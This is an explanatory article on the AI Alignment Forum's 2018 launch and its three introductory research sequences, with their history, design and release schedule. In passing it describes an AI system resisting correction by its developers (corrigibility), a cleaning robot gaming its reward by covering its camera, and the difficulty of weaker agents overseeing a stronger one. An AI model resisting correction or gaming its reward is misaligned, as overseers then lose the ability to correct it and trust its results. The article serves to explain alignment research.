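# The three research sequences that opened the AI Alignment Forum in 2018: Embedded Agency, Iterated Amplification and Value Learning

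## What were the Alignment Forum and its three launch sequences?

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers post and discuss technical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. It opened on 29 October 2018 with three ordered series of posts that its makers hoped would introduce readers to the field: Embedded Agency, Iterated Amplification and Value Learning. The developers of LessWrong, a public discussion site, built the forum. Only members can post on it, but everything they write there also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment.

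Alignment is difficult because developers cannot give a machine a goal directly. They have to use a proxy, such as a score or a set of examples, and a capable system can do very well on the proxy while serving the intended goal badly. Much of the work behind the forum concerned future systems more capable than their makers, for which such a mismatch could be catastrophic.

Researchers from three organisations wrote the three series. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 under a different name. CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI is the San Francisco AI developer that later released ChatGPT.

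The word "sequence" came from LessWrong. Yudkowsky had written a large body of essays on how to reason well, which readers came to call the Sequences. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates their writing to between 2006 and 2009. They were blog posts, but he meant people to read them in order. Later essays build on earlier ones, and essays on one theme are grouped under titles such as *Map and Territory* or *How to Actually Change Your Mind*. A book edition, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, came out in March 2015. A LessWrong regular who saw the word in 2018 would therefore have expected an ordered set of readings with a table of contents.

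### The forum before the forum

MIRI already had a research forum. Many of its early users had previously worked on decision theory in a closed email group or in posts on LessWrong. LessWrong had drawbacks for this work. Academics whom MIRI sent to the site wondered why people there were also discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter, according to the person who started the 2015 LessWrong thread *New forum for MIRI research*.

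In *Welcome!*, Benja Fallenstein (2014) greeted the first users of a site that did not yet have a name. Anyone could read it, but only invited people could post or comment. It launched publicly on 18 March 2015 with MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). The name reflected MIRI's mathematical work on what rational agency is. According to Issawiki's entry *Agent foundations*, MIRI at first used "agent foundations" for everything it did.

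When the site opened to outside contributors, Patrick LaVictoire (2015), in *Welcome, new contributors!*, listed the problems it was for:

- how an agent should decide when others can predict its decision
- how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one has neither proved nor refuted
- how an agent can model a world that contains the agent
- how to keep a system from resisting correction by its developers (corrigibility)
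- how an agent can trust an improved version of itself
- how a machine might help to specify human values, given that people have never managed it alone

The list of off-topic subjects caused more trouble. An early draft of the rules excluded recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning, and anything that nobody could yet model mathematically. One reader in the LessWrong thread called this an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and declined to take part. The moderators softened the wording to allow posts about general advances in machine learning if they applied them to the forum's problems, but the underlying disagreement remained. Objectors argued that theory and engineering have usually advanced together, and that real AI systems would look nothing like MIRI's idealised models. They suggested starting with something like a recommendation engine that shows whisky adverts to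 alcoholics, and learning how to make its output respect its creators' values. A researcher who worked with MIRI answered that safety is an easier problem for an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power, and that it is hard to say much about real computers before making progress on the imaginary one.

This forum was almost four years old when its successor replaced it, though accounts differ. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates it to 4 November 2014. Fallenstein's greeting fits that date, since it put the first contributions from non-members in early 2015 at the earliest, and MIRI reported in March 2015 that the forum had already been active in private for several months. The article about the site on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives "around 2015". In October 2018, Oliver Habryka wrote in *Announcing the new AI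 Alignment Forum* that MIRI had built and maintained the old forum "for the past two years". Habryka was LessWrong's lead developer and worked with MIRI on the handover, which gives his account some weight, but the older documents contradict it and he did not explain his figure.

By 2018 the old forum's operators found it awkward to maintain and a poor place to bring in new researchers. It also covered only one approach to alignment, and people with other approaches needed to talk to one another. The forum's team and the LessWrong team spent several months discussing a replacement built on LessWrong's code, and they announced a beta on 10 July 2018. That same day, participants in MIRI's summer programme for aspiring researchers were turning their ideas into posts. They finished so many that LessWrong readers complained they could not keep up. The organisers had not expected this, since the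 same exercise a year earlier had produced about two posts. Over the following weeks testers reported faults, many of them with mathematical notation. One found that editing a copied formula also changed the original without warning.

The beta was closed at first, then open for two months, by Habryka's count, before the launch on 29 October. He said one of the design's core goals was to make entry easier for newcomers, partly through better introductory material (the three sequences) and partly through the forum's connection to LessWrong. The old forum was to close over the following weeks. Its content moved to the new site, and its links were to redirect to the same posts there.

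### How the two sites fitted together

The forum opened with between 50 and 100 members, most of them researchers at institutions such as MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, or their collaborators. The team said membership would grow rarely and slowly. It planned to let one moderator from each of those four organisations invite people, and it put a short application form on the site for everyone else.

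The Alignment Forum automatically crossposted members' posts and comments to LessWrong, where anyone with an account could reply. Those replies stayed off the Alignment Forum so that members could hold a specialist discussion there while the wider public discussed the same text on LessWrong.

If an outsider left a good comment on LessWrong, a member could promote it to the Alignment Forum, where other members would see it and answer. During the beta, only administrators could do this. The outsider kept control of the comment and could respond to members' replies. From then on, the outsider could also vote and earn karma on the Alignment Forum. Karma is the vote total of a post, comment or user, weighted by the voters' standing, and the two sites kept separate tallies. The software would recommend people to the moderators as possible members if their work was often promoted and earned a lot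 of karma from members.

The team surveyed the people it had invited to the beta, and 34 answered. On the whole, they did not mind the forum's link with LessWrong. Asked whether it would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference, they gave a median of 3 and a mean of 3.7, and only one person answered below 3. They also wanted to read both main kinds of work. On a five-point scale of how often they would like to see each kind, theory in the style of MIRI or CHAI averaged 4.4 and machine-learning research in the style of OpenAI or DeepMind averaged 4.2. These preferences differed greatly from the old forum's rules, though the sample was small and limited to invitees.

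Some LessWrong users disliked the arrangement. In the beta thread, one reader objected to "even more explicit status stratification", since only people approved by moderators received the omega symbol (Ω) that marked Alignment Forum karma, and asked the team to at least hide the difference. The same reader liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of special-interest areas and wanted a way to filter out the alignment posts. Those who replied discussed filtering but did not address the complaint about status. One pointed to GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, which had just added a separate view for the forum's posts. Another imagined a site where all users could define their own karma scores, making the Alignment Forum one filter among many.

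The team did respond to a related worry, that members would ignore LessWrong users' comments on their posts. The developers said they were still working out the best approach and that much would depend on the number and quality of those comments. They added that, according to early feedback, members wanted the LessWrong comments to be easier to find.

A different user later made the status complaint more carefully, arguing that the badges and application process signalled two classes of people, with members as the officially approved experts, even though the membership list seemed to this user to represent one viewpoint better than it represented the field. The design gave the complaint some basis. The Alignment Forum displayed only its own karma, while LessWrong displayed both scores side by side, so the difference in rank was most visible on LessWrong, where the non-members were.

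### Some terms from decision theory and machine learning

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each available action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. The total for action *a* is the sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*). Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, with a 90% chance of arriving on time (utility 10) and a 10% chance of knocking someone over (utility −50). The short route is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the robot prefers a slow, safe route with a guaranteed utility of 5. If the designer had set the accident's utility at −30, the short route would be worth 6 and the robot would take it. A slightly wrong utility function can therefore produce quite different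 behaviour.

*Reward* is also a number, but it arrives during training, as a signal after each step the system takes. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to collect more total reward. Researchers usually discount later rewards, so the quantity to maximise is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ a little below 1. The programmer has to decide what triggers the reward, and that trigger may be only a stand-in for what the programmer wants. If a cleaning robot is rewarded whenever its camera detects no dirt, it can get as much reward by covering the camera as by cleaning.

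*Fitting a model to data* means choosing a mathematical function's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs match a set of examples. A common method is to adjust the parameters a little at a time to minimize the sum of the squared errors, (f(x) − y)², where f is the function, x is an input and y is the correct answer for that input. A neural network is such a function with very many parameters. If the inputs are situations and the answers are what a person did in them, the fitted model imitates that person. A model that does well on the examples may still do badly on other inputs, because many different functions can match the same examples and disagree everywhere else.

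### The three sequences

*Embedded Agency* is by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. Textbook models of rational choice place the agent outside its world, like a person playing a video game. A real agent, human or machine, is made of the same stuff as its surroundings and is much smaller than the world it has to think about. Garrabrant and Demski ask what it means for such an agent to reason and decide well. The question grew out of MIRI's earlier work on what it called "naturalized agency", and LaVictoire's list for the old forum already included a version of it.

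*Iterated Amplification* collects the work of Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, who had also written for MIRI's old forum. He asks how people can train an AI system on tasks too difficult for them to perform or judge unaided, so that it still tries to do what they want. In each round of his proposal, a person answers hard questions with help from several copies of the current AI system, and a new system learns to imitate that assisted person. Copies of the new system then assist in the next round.

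Rohin Shah of CHAI wrote part of *Value Learning* and compiled the rest from other people's posts. It starts from the seemingly obvious idea that, since nobody can write down a utility function for human values, a machine should infer one from how people behave. Shah asks whether that could work for an AI capable enough to act on the result without limit, and whether a safe AI needs such a utility function at all.

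## Why were these three chosen to open the forum?

The founders explained what the three sequences were for, but they do not seem to have published a reason for choosing these three. At the launch, Habryka hoped they would introduce "some of the most important core ideas in AI Alignment" and become a major part of how new people got involved in the research. He asked readers who already knew the ideas for feedback on the posts as they came out. The team also described the sequences as covering "some of the major approaches to alignment", but never claimed that these were the best approaches or a complete set.

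The team explained why it built the forum more fully than why it chose these sequences. It believed that solving alignment would require coordination among many researchers with very different approaches at many organisations. By 2018 there were already several blogs about alignment, but none suited a discussion among the 50 to 100 people then in the field, and people who did discuss it elsewhere were unsure what knowledge they could assume everyone shared. A common set of readings would help with that, although the team did not make the connection itself. When Raymond Arnold announced the beta in July, he gave the old forum's narrow scope as one reason for replacing it, but he did not mention the sequences.

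Later statements add little. A week after the launch, Shah (2018) wrote in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, his weekly research summary, that the sequences were "meant to teach some of the key ideas in AI alignment", but he did not explain why value learning was one of the subjects.

Years later, Habryka described the forum's track record in Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, when he applied for funding for the nonprofit that now runs both sites, but he did not discuss how the team had chosen the launch sequences. He listed some of the posts he thought best, which gives some idea of what he valued by then. The list includes Embedded Agency but not Value Learning. For Christiano's research agenda, he chose an explanatory FAQ by Alex Zhu over Christiano's own sequence.

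### What the first members wanted to read

The survey of beta invitees gives some idea of who the sequences were for. The team asked people to imagine seeing one post a day and to say how often they would want each kind. A score of 1 meant once a year, 2 every three or four months, 3 every month or two, 4 every week or two, and 5 a third of all posts. The LessWrong team printed the averages from the 34 replies again in 2021, in *Welcome & FAQ!*:

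| Kind of post | Mean score |
|---|---|
| New theory typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning research typical of OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods, assumptions and agendas | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations and summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal work on interesting topics with an uncertain link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of core background questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
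| Interesting technical ideas with no link to alignment | 2.2 |
| Typical forecasting of when artificial general intelligence will arrive | 2.2 |

Respondents wanted new theory about twice as often as they wanted explanations of old work, since the two scored 4.4 and 3.7 on a scale where each step is roughly two to four times as frequent as the one below it. Explanations still ranked fourth of eight. But the team planned to release about one sequence post a day for six to eight weeks, and even respondents who gave explanations the top score were asking for only about ten a month.

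To the extent that the sequences repackaged earlier work, they mainly served newcomers. They had something for members too, as Shah wanted the first part of his sequence to be a quick reference for existing researchers as well as a way to teach the ideas. He and Christiano also expected newcomers to be fairly well prepared. Shah assumed at least a passing familiarity with machine learning, and Christiano's preface recommended a working understanding of machine learning, statistics and online learning (methods that update a system as each new piece of data arrives).

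The survey cannot explain why the team chose these subjects, because its questions were about kinds of posts, not about which approaches most needed an introduction. The team also did not say whether it had already chosen the three sequences when it sent out the survey.

Respondents also predicted how much they would write. Their predictions totaled 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day, or about one post a month and one comment every ten or eleven days per person. The sequences alone, at one post a day, would match the respondents' predicted output of posts. The team promised, with a winking emoticon, to report on everyone's accuracy in a year, but seems not to have done so. It left the forecast out when it reprinted the survey in *Welcome & FAQ!*.

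According to the same FAQ, the whole forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in nearly three years, or a little under two posts and eight or nine comments a day. This is well above the forecast. But the posts and comments came from several hundred people, and the totals may include posts imported from the old forum, so they don't show whether the 34 respondents predicted their own behaviour correctly.

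### What the forum could have introduced instead

The forum's team worked with researchers on three longer introductions to particular subjects instead of starting with a general survey of the field. A survey already existed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), published in May, five months before the launch, listed the safety problems that researchers had identified for artificial general intelligence and covered recent work on solving them. It was meant to be easy to follow. The three sequences gave newcomers more depth and something to discuss post by post, but they left a lot out.

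One omission was debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed at OpenAI in May 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. If the question is whether a very long proof is correct, the judge could not check all of it, but the system arguing that the proof fails can point to one bad step, and the judge only has to check that step. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, with Shah and the researcher Buck Shlegeris, covered debate as a separate topic alongside amplification and value learning.

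**Impact measures** address a different problem, which is that nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. For example, a designer might tell a robot to carry a box across a room and forget to mention the vase in its path. The designer can instead subtract a general penalty for changing the world. The robot then maximises R − λd, where R is the reward for the task, d measures how much the robot has changed things compared with some baseline (such as what would have happened if it had done nothing), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The robot breaks the vase if λ is too small, and may do nothing if λ is too large.

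Most of the difficulty is in defining d. In June 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed measuring how far the robot had cut off situations it could otherwise have reached. Breaking the vase scores badly because no later action can restore the vase. In September, Alexander Turner proposed on LessWrong measuring changes in the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

With **reward modelling**, people judge a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the system trains on the predicted scores. In the recursive version, AI helpers trained the same way help people judge harder tasks. Christiano later compared this with amplification in the thread under his preface. Because people judge the results afterwards, the system can take actions that they could not have recognised as good in advance. This lets it be more capable, but a group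 of weaker agents then has to keep a stronger one in check, and failure could be catastrophic. Christiano thought the method would clearly break down in some possible situations, though quite plausibly only long after AI had transformed the world. He was not comfortable relying on that delay in his own research. He called the difference a methodological choice and said most people cared more about whether an algorithm worked in practice.

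Eric Drexler's **Comprehensive AI Services** was more of a challenge to the usual picture of advanced AI. He argued that AI development could produce many specialised services, including some that build other services, without needing a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals. Together, these services could do what people expect of a superintelligent agent. Shah discussed the idea near the start of his *AI Alignment 2018 2019 Review*, as part of the basic analysis of AI risk. He had also mentioned it at the end of Value Learning as one alternative to giving an AI the right utility function.

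Even these four leave out much of what researchers were doing. The issue of Shah's newsletter that covered the launch also had headings for verification (proving that a trained network will behave within certain limits) and for handling groups of agents.

### How well the possible explanations fit

Perhaps the team thought these three subjects mattered most, which is the plainest reading of Habryka's announcement. The team cannot have meant that all three approaches were likely to succeed. Shah wrote in his preface that the obvious form of ambitious value learning (inferring from human behaviour a utility function that a very capable AI could safely maximise) faced major and possibly insurmountable problems. Christiano was more hopeful about amplification, which he considered the most concrete framework available for aligning powerful machine learning with human interests, but he still called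 it preliminary.

Another possibility is that the team wanted a balance among institutions. MIRI's version of the announcement gave each author's employer, and MIRI, OpenAI and CHAI had one sequence each. The team was trying to bring researchers from different organisations together, so dividing the sequences among them would have made sense. Others saw Value Learning as CHAI's work to some extent; the *December 2018 EA Newsletter* (2018) reported it under the centre's news.

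This explanation does not easily account for DeepMind, which had no sequence even though the team was asking it for a moderator, as it was asking the other three organisations. DeepMind had material to draw on, since Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini had published an overview of its safety research in September 2018 that divided the work into specification, robustness and assurance. The team may have asked DeepMind for a sequence and been turned down, but nobody has said so.

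Value Learning was also less of a CHAI product than its label suggests. The two posts after Shah's opening one were by Christiano and Stuart Armstrong, neither of whom worked at CHAI. By 2021 Shah had moved to DeepMind, so when the team recommended the same sequences in *Welcome & FAQ!*, it credited Value Learning to "Rohin Shah of DeepMind", adding an institution that had been missing from the original list.

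Existing material would have made Iterated Amplification and Value Learning easier to produce. Christiano had been writing about his ideas on his blog, ai-alignment.com, and in his preface he offered the sequence to readers who wanted something more structured. Shah told a reader who asked for a bibliography that the first part of Value Learning was mostly a collection of existing posts.

The availability of existing text cannot fully explain the choice, though. When Shah introduced his sequence, he was still assembling the second part and said only that it would "hopefully" follow. Some of the omitted subjects had plenty of text. The debate paper was five months old at the launch, and there were two recent proposals for impact measures. Availability better explains why the other two subjects were left out. Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published their main paper on recursive reward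 modelling in November 2018, about three weeks after the forum opened, and Drexler's full report on AI services came out in January 2019.

Whether someone was available to do the work may have mattered more. To turn papers into a sequence, someone had to choose an order, fill the gaps and answer comments for weeks. Habryka wrote that his team had been "coordinating with AI alignment researchers to create" the sequences, which would fit a choice that depended partly on who agreed to take part. But he did not say whom the team had approached or who had proposed the subjects.

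The explanation closest to what the founders wrote is that the three sequences covered a broad range of research. They start from different questions: what an agent is when it is part of the world, how people can train a system on work they cannot check, and what goal a machine should have. In *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano (2018) introduced his subject as "one current approach to alignment", and Shah used nearly the same words on the contents page of *Value Learning*. A newcomer who read all three would have met both MIRI's theory and research aimed at modern machine learning, the two kinds of work that members most wanted.

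In 2021 the team described the sequences as covering "several different paradigms of thought", but it was describing a reading list rather than explaining its decision from three years earlier. By then it had added a fourth sequence, Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*. The list's long life is weak evidence that the original choice was deliberate. A reader complained under the FAQ that it was out of date and had nothing on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), and someone in the same discussion wrote that they had been meaning to update it for a while. But in August 2026 the forum still recommended the same four sequences under the heading *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*.

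A wish for breadth would explain why debate had no sequence. Christiano helped to invent it, and like amplification it is a way for people to supervise AI on questions too hard for them to judge alone, so a sequence on debate would have added less variety than one on the other omitted topics. The omission of impact measures is harder to explain. They were a distinct approach, researchers had published on them before the launch, and some of the main work came from DeepMind, the only one of the four organisations without a sequence. The subject could also fill a sequence, since Turner began one called *Reframing Impact* in 2019. Institutional balance, available material and breadth would all have been reasons to include impact measures, and nobody involved has explained why the forum opened without them.

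## How were the sequences put together and released?

Garrabrant and Demski wrote Embedded Agency as new material. Christiano assembled most of Iterated Amplification from posts on his blog, ai-alignment.com. Shah built the first part of Value Learning around other people's posts, then wrote most of the rest himself while the series was coming out. Embedded Agency was complete within three weeks of the launch, but the other two continued into February 2019.

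### New writing and reprints

Embedded Agency came out in two forms. When MIRI announced the launch in its newsletter, it linked to two versions of the opening chapter, one in ordinary text and a shorter one that the authors had drawn by hand. The forum ran the drawn version first, in five chapters and an afterword, and posted the full text on 15 November. LessWrong (2018) listed a reading time of 54 minutes for the full text but only one minute for the drawn chapter *Robust Delegation*, presumably because the software that estimates reading times could not count words inside pictures. A lightly rewritten version followed as a paper in early 2019.

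Much of the research behind the newly written sequences was older. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) listed 51 works in the order they come up. The list runs from Charles Goodhart's 1981 paper on British monetary policy to posts on MIRI's old forum. It also includes three pieces by Christiano that reappear as posts in Iterated Amplification, so the two sequences' material overlapped slightly.

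For Iterated Amplification, the launch announcement that MIRI carried used the credit "written and compiled by Paul Christiano". The contents page that Christiano curated has 23 posts, counting the preface. He wrote 21 of them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote one, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded the research nonprofit Ought, wrote another. At least six of the 23 had an earlier life:

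- *The Steering Problem* is a shortened version of a document from 2014.
- *Learning with Catastrophes* dates from 2016, on Christiano's blog.
- *Security Amplification* first came out on 26 October 2016.
- Cotra's explanation of the whole scheme was on Christiano's blog by March 2018.
- *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance* was on the blog in 2018.
- *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* is a short notice of a 2018 paper by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei.

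The preface was clearly new. The sequence drew largely on the blog, but the exact history of the other 16 posts is harder to establish.

Value Learning mixed old and new material differently. Its first part has six posts after the preface. Shah wrote the first and last, and between them he placed posts by Christiano, Stuart Armstrong and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, plus one by Steinhardt and Owain Evans. Armstrong's post had appeared twice before, since LessWrong's *Value Learning* page also lists two versions from October 2017 under the same title.

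Shah chose these posts because he thought they made the most important points simply and concisely, and he wanted to give them "a unifying narrative". He warned that they came from several subcultures with different vocabularies and assumptions, and asked readers to tell him if anything seemed odd.

Shah wrote eight of the nine posts dated on the same page after the first part, and Christiano wrote the other. That brings Shah's total to 11 of the sequence's 16 dated posts. Value Learning looked like an anthology at first, but its compiler ended up writing far more specifically for it than Iterated Amplification's compiler seems to have done for that sequence.

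### The release calendar

The team had promised about one post a day, from any of the three sequences, for six to eight weeks. The dates below come from LessWrong's daily archive and topic pages.

| Period | Embedded Agency | Iterated Amplification | Value Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Oct–11 Nov 2018 | 29 Oct; 4, 8 Nov | 10 Nov (preface) | 30 Oct (preface); 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 Nov |
| 12–30 Nov | 15 Nov (full text) | 13, 15, 22, 25 (two posts), 27, 30 Nov | none |
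| 1–5 Dec | finished | 2, 5 Dec | 1, 3 Dec |
| 6–31 Dec | finished | none | none |
| January 2019 | finished | 6, 9, 13, 16, 20, 24, 28, 31 Jan | 10, 12, 15, 19, 20, 26 Jan |
| February | finished | 6 Feb | 3 Feb |

A few posts have no date in these lists, but the order of the sequences narrows down when most of them came out. Three chapters of Embedded Agency are undated, and three days with no listed post fit them: 31 October, 2 November and 6 November. If the chapters came out on those days, Embedded Agency and Value Learning posts alternated daily, and the forum published exactly 14 sequence posts in its first 14 days. Iterated Amplification replaced Embedded Agency in the alternation on 10 November.

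MIRI had expected to release Embedded Agency "over the coming week". The drawn series took ten days because it shared a release schedule with the other sequences, and the full text came a week after that. *The Steering Problem*, which Christiano posted on 13 November, ended with a note that the full text would appear the next day, but it came out a day late, on the evening of the 15th. Four minutes earlier, Habryka had posted a warning that the site was changing hosting providers and would probably have some hiccups. He did not say whether the move had caused the delay.

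Daily posting stopped in mid-November. Embedded Agency had finished, and Value Learning paused for nearly three weeks, though Shah had told readers to expect a short break after its first part. Only Iterated Amplification continued, with a post every two or three days.

The two sequences alternated again in early December, with four posts in five days. After Stuhlmüller's *Factored Cognition* on 5 December, neither had another dated post that month. The holidays may explain part of the gap, but 6 December is early for a holiday break, and neither the team nor the authors seem to have announced a reason. Both series resumed in January, and each had a post on the 20th.

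At one post a day, the original plan would have taken six and a half weeks, within the team's estimate. That counts 46 posts, with seven in Embedded Agency, 23 in Iterated Amplification and 16 dated posts in Value Learning. But in a draft contents page, Christiano planned a slower pace for his own sequence, averaging a post every two or three days. Starting on 10 November, its 23 posts would have taken between 44 and 66 days. Even at the faster end, the sequence would have finished on 24 December, exactly eight weeks after the launch, with no room for a break.

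Christiano kept to this pace at first, publishing the 12 posts up to 5 December about 2.3 days apart. The ten from 6 January to 6 February came out about 3.4 days apart. The forum had published only 28 of the 46 posts by the end of the eighth week, so the slower pace in January contributed much less to the delay than the break in December.

The last post with a reliable date is *Security Amplification*, published on 6 February 2019, 100 days after the launch. A notice on the previous post had given its release date as 2 February. Christiano's *Meta-execution*, the final post in its sequence, was due on 8 February but is dated 1 November 2018, nine days before the sequence's preface. The most likely explanation is that the site kept the date on which someone first loaded the draft.

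### How the format helped readers

A sequence gives readers several kinds of help that a blog archive does not, starting with a preface. Both compilers used theirs to explain who should read on. Shah asked only for some familiarity with machine learning, and he gave a sample sentence so that readers could test themselves. They knew enough if they could follow a sentence about choosing a model's parameters "to maximize the log probability that the model assigns to the observed dataset". He was unsure how hard the posts would be for readers who couldn't, because he no longer remembered what it was like to lack his intuitions about machine learning.

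Readers then used the open comments under the preface to discuss the sample sentence, asking why anyone would maximise the logarithm of a probability instead of the probability. The practical reason is that the probability of a whole dataset is the product of many small numbers. If a model gives each of 1,000 independent examples a probability of 0.1, the product is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, too small for the number formats programmers commonly use. With logarithms, the computer adds instead of multiplying and gets 1,000 × ln 0.1, or about −2,303. A larger probability always has a larger logarithm, so the same parameters come out best either way. One commenter cautioned that this does not carry over to averages, because the choice with the highest expected log probability may differ from the one with the highest expected probability.

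Shah wanted more discussion of this kind. His sequence had no exercises, so he suggested that readers use the comments to summarise a post's main point, describe a confusion, or help someone else with theirs. He himself would try to disprove each argument until he felt he understood it. He could not promise to answer most comments.

The prefaces gave quite different advice about reading order. Christiano said his sequence did not build up to "a big reveal". Each post after the first part was meant to stand on its own as an answer to a question raised by earlier posts. He suggested that some people might prefer to start with the third part, where he sets out the scheme, and go back if they got lost. People who already understood the scheme could jump around in the fourth and fifth parts. He also said that readers bored by the first part could skip it, but if later parts bored them too, things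 would probably not improve.

Shah told people to read his sequence carefully and in order, because many points would not make sense otherwise. Several people had written the posts, and each post had once stood alone, but Shah used them as steps in one argument about whether a particular approach could work. Christiano, by contrast, was describing a research programme from several sides. On his contents page he noted that the first four posts of the third part all describe variants of the same idea, and he recommended concentrating on whichever was clearest and skimming the others.

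Named parts make either kind of reading easier. *Iterated Amplification* has five, which cover the problem, the intuitions behind the scheme, the scheme itself, what remains to be done, and possible ways of doing it. Each has a short introduction. In one of these, Christiano wrote that the intuitions might matter more than the scheme, although they were much less formal. The introduction to the second part of *Value Learning* appears on the contents page, so newcomers can learn why the subject changes before they read any posts. It explains that giving an AI the correct utility function has turned out to be difficult, so Shah goes back to the arguments for using utility functions at all.

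Christiano's contents page on GreaterWrong numbers the parts from zero, so his "third section" is part 2. A newcomer who opens part 3 instead will read about the open problems without having seen the scheme.

Shah also put a note at the top of each post in his sequence, explaining what it covered and who should read it. The notes helped readers who already knew some of the material and let him introduce other authors' work without rewriting it.

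Because the three sequences shared one calendar, posts had notices at the bottom for both the next post in any sequence and the next post in the same sequence. Christiano's preface of 10 November ended with a notice that Shah's *Future Directions for Ambitious Value Learning* would appear the next day and that Iterated Amplification would continue on Tuesday the 13th. Both came out on time. These notices are now out of date, but the site's own links still work. The LessWrong page for *The Steering Problem* links to the previous and next posts, and readers who log in can save their place.

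### Problems with the format

Reprinting saved the authors work, but old posts did not always fit their new setting. *The Steering Problem* is the clearest example. Christiano noted at the end that later posts in the sequence had superseded most of the original document. He cut sections 3 and 4, but the shortened version still refers readers to them for further reasons and possible approaches. It also kept a sample question for a forecasting machine about whether a third party would win the US presidency in 2016, an election that was already over when the sequence appeared in 2018.

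The larger difficulty was that the post assumes someone already has machines with human-level abilities and discusses how to make them useful, whereas the rest of the sequence is about training a system from the start. Ben Pace, one of the forum's developers, commented that it was the first post to make him feel he understood the motivation for Christiano's research. Another reader, who had been through much of the sequence twice, asked him to explain why, because they were still confused about the post's role in the sequence and suspected that they had misunderstood something. Both reactions are reasonable, because the post explains why the research matters but introduces a slightly different problem from the one that the next 21 posts address.

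*Security Amplification* has a similar problem near the end, where Christiano describes experiments he did "last summer". He wrote this in 2016, so anyone reading it in February 2019 would have thought of the wrong summer until they reached the original date at the bottom.

An author's changes of mind are harder to present clearly. Christiano added a note to *Security Amplification* saying that meta-execution, a way of building a stronger agent out of many copies of a weaker one, clearly could not achieve security amplification on its own. In the next post, he introduces meta-execution as "my current proposal" for achieving it. Anyone reading in order therefore sees the correction before the claim, and readers who skip to the second post, as his preface allows, may never see the correction.

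Other second thoughts appear only in the comments. A newcomer who found Iterated Amplification through the forum's FAQ noticed that many of the posts were from 2018 and asked whether anyone was still pursuing the idea. Christiano answered under the preface that it was still a plausible way to train very capable systems, but he now saw limits on what such systems could do, which had led him to another method. In the comments on Value Learning, a reviewer understood Shah to be arguing that the best route to safe AI was to build systems that do not pursue goals. Shah replied that he might have believed this when he wrote the sequence, though he doubted it, and certainly no longer did.

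Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated every version of Embedded Agency in August 2020, and in their reading list they replaced a cited draft with the finished paper. Revising was easier for them than for Shah or Christiano because they had written the whole sequence together and recently. Shah would have had to revise other people's posts, and Christiano had years of his own posts to go through. Shah intended to revise his own preface significantly once the second half of his sequence was ready, but it still describes the sequence as upcoming.

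A reader noticed that the contents page for Iterated Amplification omitted *Security Amplification* and *Meta-execution*, even though the notices under the posts presented them as the next two instalments. This mattered because many newcomers start from that page and could not have told from it that the sequence continued. The page now includes both, as does GreaterWrong's version.

The draft contents page is also still on LessWrong, where Christiano's sequence is still listed as "upcoming". It includes two posts that are not in the finished version, *Universality and Security Amplification* and *Approval-Maximizing Representations*, and a four-part appendix, Alex Zhu's FAQ on Christiano's research. Zhu had already published the FAQ on LessWrong in July 2018, and Christiano does not seem to have explained why he left it out.

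## What does Embedded Agency argue?

Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody yet understands, even in theory, how an agent can reason and choose well when it is part of the world it is thinking about. They begin with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. To him, the game is a function that turns a series of button presses into a series of pictures on a screen. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he can be unsure only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

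Emmy is a robot who lives in the world she wants to change. She has no function that maps her actions to outcomes. Her choice is itself a fact about the world, and since she will only ever take one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. Her mind is a small part of the world, so it can't hold an accurate model of the whole. She can rebuild herself, but might damage her goals in the process. Her parts might also start to work against one another.

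Each of these difficulties leads to one of the sequence's four problems. Decision theory is about how Emmy can choose without a clear line between her and the world. Embedded world-models is about how she can think about something bigger than she is. Robust delegation is about how she can trust an improved version of herself, and subsystem alignment is about how she can keep her parts working towards her goals. The problems overlap. For example, a world much bigger than Emmy may contain copies of her, which would make it hard to say where her own actions end.

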